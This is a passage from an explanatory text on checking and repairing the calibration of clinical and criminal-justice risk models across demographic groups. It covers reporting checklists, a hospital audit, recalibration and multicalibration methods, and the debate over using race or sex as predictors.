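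Their checklist also includes a problem that the ten questions above don't cover, which is that people may respond differently to the same score. In one study that Wang and colleagues cite, judges read about fictional defendants, with or without an estimate of the risk of reoffending. With the estimate, the probability of a jail sentence fell from 59.5 to 44.4 percent for affluent defendants and rose from 45.8 to 61.2 percent for relatively poor ones. A calibration plot would not show this, so a validator should also ask for decisions broken down by group among people with the same score.

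Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, wrote questions for doctors with the help of three clinicians and three patients with type 2 diabetes. The first questions are about who developed a tool, for what purpose and for which population. Applying the questions to the fetal growth charts used in Denmark, which are based on Scandinavian data, raised the concern that doctors may class healthy babies of Southeast Asian descent as too small and order needless tests. A doctor can raise such a concern without data, but measuring the error requires outcomes by group.

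### Reporting and risk-of-bias guidance

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides the current standard for reporting medical prediction models, a 27-item checklist that replaces the 2015 version. Several items apply directly to the plot by group. Researchers should report whether they assessed the outcome consistently across sociodemographic groups, how well the model performs in key subgroups, with confidence intervals, and any recalibration for particular groups. Items on the study protocol and registration partly cover question 9.

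*TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) says that studies should report at least discrimination and calibration, including calibration plots. It recommends evaluating the model separately, on representative data, for groups that were under-represented when the model was built. It also warns that rebalancing the training data to make a rare event more common produces probabilities that are too high.

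Together, these items come close to requiring a plot by group, but a study could satisfy their wording with one calibration plot for everyone and an AUC for each group. Collins and colleagues also stress that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality, so a complete report can still describe a bad model.

The companion tool for judging quality is PROBAST+AI, which has 34 questions, 16 about developing a model and 18 about evaluating one. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) say in *PROBAST+AI* that they considered fairness throughout. Some questions do concern it indirectly, such as whether the data are representative and whether the outcome was defined and assessed in a similar way for all participants. Another is whether performance, such as calibration, was evaluated appropriately. None of the 34 questions mentions calibration by group.

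A low risk of bias in PROBAST+AI means that a study's performance figures are trustworthy, not that the model performs well. A careful study showing that the model for A and B fails for B could earn that rating. So could a study that reports only the pooled curve, since that curve is accurate too. Moons and colleagues caution that the ultimate assessment of fairness comes when a model is in daily use, which is a reason to ask question 10 before approval.

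Researchers who look for bias rarely compare calibration across groups. *Unmasking Bias in AI* (2023), a review of studies of models built on health records, found 12 that used formal fairness measures. Nine compared error rates, and only one compared outcome rates at a given prediction.

### What one hospital audit cost and found

Staff at Stanford Health Care audited two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within about a year. Doctors use these estimates to decide when to discuss patients' wishes for end-of-life care. One model was the End-of-Life Index from Epic, a maker of health-record software, and the other was the hospital's own. The audit covered primary care, cancer wards and general hospital medicine, and included calibration plots and observed-to-expected ratios by sex, age, ethnicity and combinations of these.

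Waiting to see which patients died would have taken too long, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care. The team counted a "no" as the outcome.

The work took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours, asking doctors for answers took 24, and designing a reward scheme that offered chocolates took another 24. The doctors needed only 9 hours to give and record their answers. The team estimated that a repeat would take 75 hours.

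The audit found no differences by sex. On the cancer wards, the Epic index predicted far fewer deaths than the doctors did. The observed-to-expected ratio was 3.0 overall, 6.9 for Hispanic patients whose recorded race was "Other", and 9.0 for the men among them. Doctors would not have been surprised by the deaths of 22 patients in this Hispanic group. The index flagged 2 of the 22, and none of the 13 who were men.

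These figures compare the model with doctors' opinions, which may be wrong, and to different degrees for different groups. The team also calculated its sample sizes for the overall ratio, which required only 19 patients on the cancer wards. That is far too few to compare groups, and many subgroups had fewer than ten patients for a given measure. Nine of the ten staff members surveyed still said that calibration by group would affect their decision to use a model, and eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits.

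### A new intercept or slope for each group

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and converts its scores separately for each group:

logit(new score) = α_g + ζ_g · logit(old score).

The two numbers are the intercept and slope of the group's recalibration curve, which the validator has already estimated. For group B they are 0.51 and 0.90. A score of 0.20 has a logit of −1.386. Multiplying by 0.90 and adding 0.51 gives −0.738, which corresponds to a probability of 0.32. A simpler version keeps the slope at 1 and changes only the intercept, which is 0.65 for group B.

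| Old score | Outcome rate in B | New score, intercept only | New score, intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

With either version, the clinic treats 900 members of B instead of 300. The same formula lowers A's scores to 0.09, 0.17 and 0.34, which changes no decisions at the 30 percent threshold. The developers should still correct both groups so that the pooled curve stays on the diagonal.

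Changing only the intercept is usually better for a small group because it means estimating one number instead of two. Even that estimate can be imprecise. If the data included 75 members of B instead of 1,500, the new score for people who originally scored 0.20 could easily fall anywhere between 0.22 and 0.44.

Riley and colleagues describe a breast cancer study in which this kind of repair worked well. Snell and colleagues tested a model of the risk of death in eight countries, and the 95 percent prediction interval for the calibration slope in a new country ran from 0.41 to 1.58. When they re-estimated the baseline death rate in each country and left the predictors' effects unchanged, the interval narrowed to 0.93 to 1.08. I², the share of the variation between countries' results that reflects real differences instead of chance, fell from 98 to 35 percent.

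Changing the intercept of a logistic model does not change the calibration slope as defined earlier, so the slope in this study must also have reflected errors in level. The model apparently had the right predictors and roughly the right weights, but the wrong baseline for each country. To get the same benefit, a country needs enough local data to estimate its own baseline.

Recalibrating for one grouping can leave errors in another. The developers of SCORE2, a European model of cardiovascular risk, calibrated it to four regions with different average risks and made separate versions for women and men. But Chakradeo and colleagues cite Dutch studies in which the model performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. After a repair, the validator should redraw all the planned group curves, not just the ones that prompted it.

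### Changing the model or its outcome

Recalibration can't help if the model ranks a group's members badly. The developers can instead refit the model with group membership as a predictor. The simplest version shifts the log-odds of every member of a group by the same amount, much like a new intercept. Adding interactions lets a predictor such as blood pressure count for more in one group than in another, but each interaction adds another coefficient to estimate from the smaller group's data.

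Sometimes the only solution is a new model. Riley and colleagues give the example of the Cambridge diabetes risk score, which was developed in mostly white areas of Britain. QDiabetes, which was developed on a more ethnically diverse set of practices, is better at separating people who develop diabetes from those who don't.

Better features can close the gap without a group label. For example, a model could use the number of cigarettes smoked per day instead of a yes-or-no answer about smoking. This is the most attractive repair when the missing feature is known and cheap to collect. The developers still have to show that the new feature brings the curves together, since it may improve predictions in both groups without changing the gap.

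All these repairs depend on the recorded outcome being the right one. If it is biased, recalibration builds the bias into the scores, so the first repair to consider is switching to a different outcome measure, as with the care-management algorithm.

### Multicalibration post-processing

When many overlapping groups matter, separate formulas for each group become unmanageable, because two would apply to an older woman, one for older people and one for women. Multicalibration algorithms adjust the scores step by step instead. The original algorithm searches for a group and a range of scores where the average error exceeds a tolerance, shifts those people's scores by that error, and repeats this until no such errors remain.

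With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm might start with group B at a score of 0.10 and raise those 600 scores to 0.19. It would then correct B at 0.20 and 0.40 and A at 0.40, but leave A's smaller errors at 0.10 and 0.20 alone. When groups overlap, correcting one can create errors in another, so the algorithm may adjust the same people's scores several times. It still finishes, because every correction lowers the mean squared error.

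In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues tested whether multicalibration is worth the trouble. They used five tabular, two image and two text datasets, defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each, and ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. They measured success by the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group.

For simple neural networks trained on tabular data, such as records of credit defaults, the algorithms did not improve on ordinary training. They did help with models that were already poorly calibrated, and with large image and language models. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which apply the same correction to everyone's scores, sometimes did nearly as well with far less computing.

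The algorithms also need a lot of data, and data used for the correction can't be used for training. According to the theory that Hansen and colleagues cite, the original algorithm's guarantee requires 16 times as many people if the permitted error is halved. Users also have to try many settings to keep the algorithm from fitting noise. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) points out that these algorithms also have to round the scores to a limited set of values at every step.

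The good results for Platt scaling and isotonic regression do not apply to the model for groups A and B. Its pooled curve is already on the diagonal, so isotonic regression would change nothing. The study suggests trying the simple methods first when the pooled curve is off the diagonal as well as the group curves.

### Withdrawing the model

Withdrawing the model makes sense if the only available outcome is badly biased, if a group's curve changes too much between sites for any correction to last, or if the group is too small to recalibrate and the errors are dangerous. The model can be withdrawn for just one group. Riley and colleagues mention that NICE advised against using QRISK2 for people with diabetes, which prompted researchers to test the model in that group. Chakradeo and colleagues describe a more permanent solution for type 1 diabetes. General models underestimated cardiovascular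 risk in people with the condition, so researchers built a separate model, the Steno Type 1 Risk Engine.

Whether to withdraw the model depends on what will replace it. If doctors would otherwise rely on their own judgement, the validator should ask how accurate that judgement is for group B. A model that underestimates B's risk may still be better than no model, especially if the doctors know that it does.

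### Should a score use race or sex?

New intercepts, group predictors and multicalibration for demographic groups all require knowing each person's group at the time of scoring. Two people with the same medical or criminal history can then receive different scores because of their race or sex.

The main argument for allowing this is that ignoring a real difference also harms people, as when COMPAS overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Wisconsin uses sex-specific tools to avoid this bias. Similarly, Chakradeo and colleagues cite research that found US breast cancer screening would have to start ten years earlier for Black patients than for White patients to reach similar detection rates.

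The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the question in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS scores, argued that the tool's use of sex violated his right to due process. The court disagreed, reasoning that including sex made the tool more accurate, which benefits defendants as well as the justice system. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in choosing the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports containing the scores must include warnings about the tool.

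Loomis said COMPAS used sex as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared offenders with others of the same sex. The difference matters for calibration. If a score of 7 means "riskier than about 60 percent of your own sex", women and men have the same spread of scores, and their curves cannot match because men reoffend more often. Ranking people within their own sex would therefore produce the kind of gap that a sex-specific tool is supposed to remove.

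Opponents of using group labels in a model argue that a label can turn past disadvantage into a prediction about a person. A calculator introduced in 2007 to estimate the chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean gave lower estimates for African American and Hispanic women. According to Chakradeo and colleagues, the difference probably reflected factors such as income, education and insurance, and the calculator steered non-White women towards further surgery. Its developers removed race and ethnicity in 2021. Wang and colleagues mention that the National Football League used race-based adjustments in dementia tests, which made it harder for Black players to qualify for concussion payments. The league later announced that it would end the practice.

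Race is also a crude predictor, because a label such as "Asian" covers very different groups and hospital records often list race incorrectly or omit it. Sex is easier to record and has clearer biological links to many diseases, which partly explains why its use in medicine is less controversial. QRISK3 and PREVENT have separate equations for women and men, but only QRISK3 includes ethnicity.

Removing race from a model does not remove the difference in outcomes. If the success rate is lower for some women under current conditions, a calculator without race will overstate their chances unless other features account for the difference. More of them may then go through labour that ends in emergency surgery. Including race corrects the number but can make a preventable difference look like a fact about the patient. The stronger the evidence that unequal care causes the gap, the better the case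 for leaving race out and changing the care. Where the cause is unknown and a wrong score leads to undertreatment, as for group B, there is a good case for using the group label until the developers find a better feature.

By law, American lenders may not use race or sex to decide who gets credit, so when the curves diverge they can only look for better features or predict a different outcome. For most consumer loans other than mortgages, they also may not ask applicants about race, so a validator has to infer race before drawing the curves.
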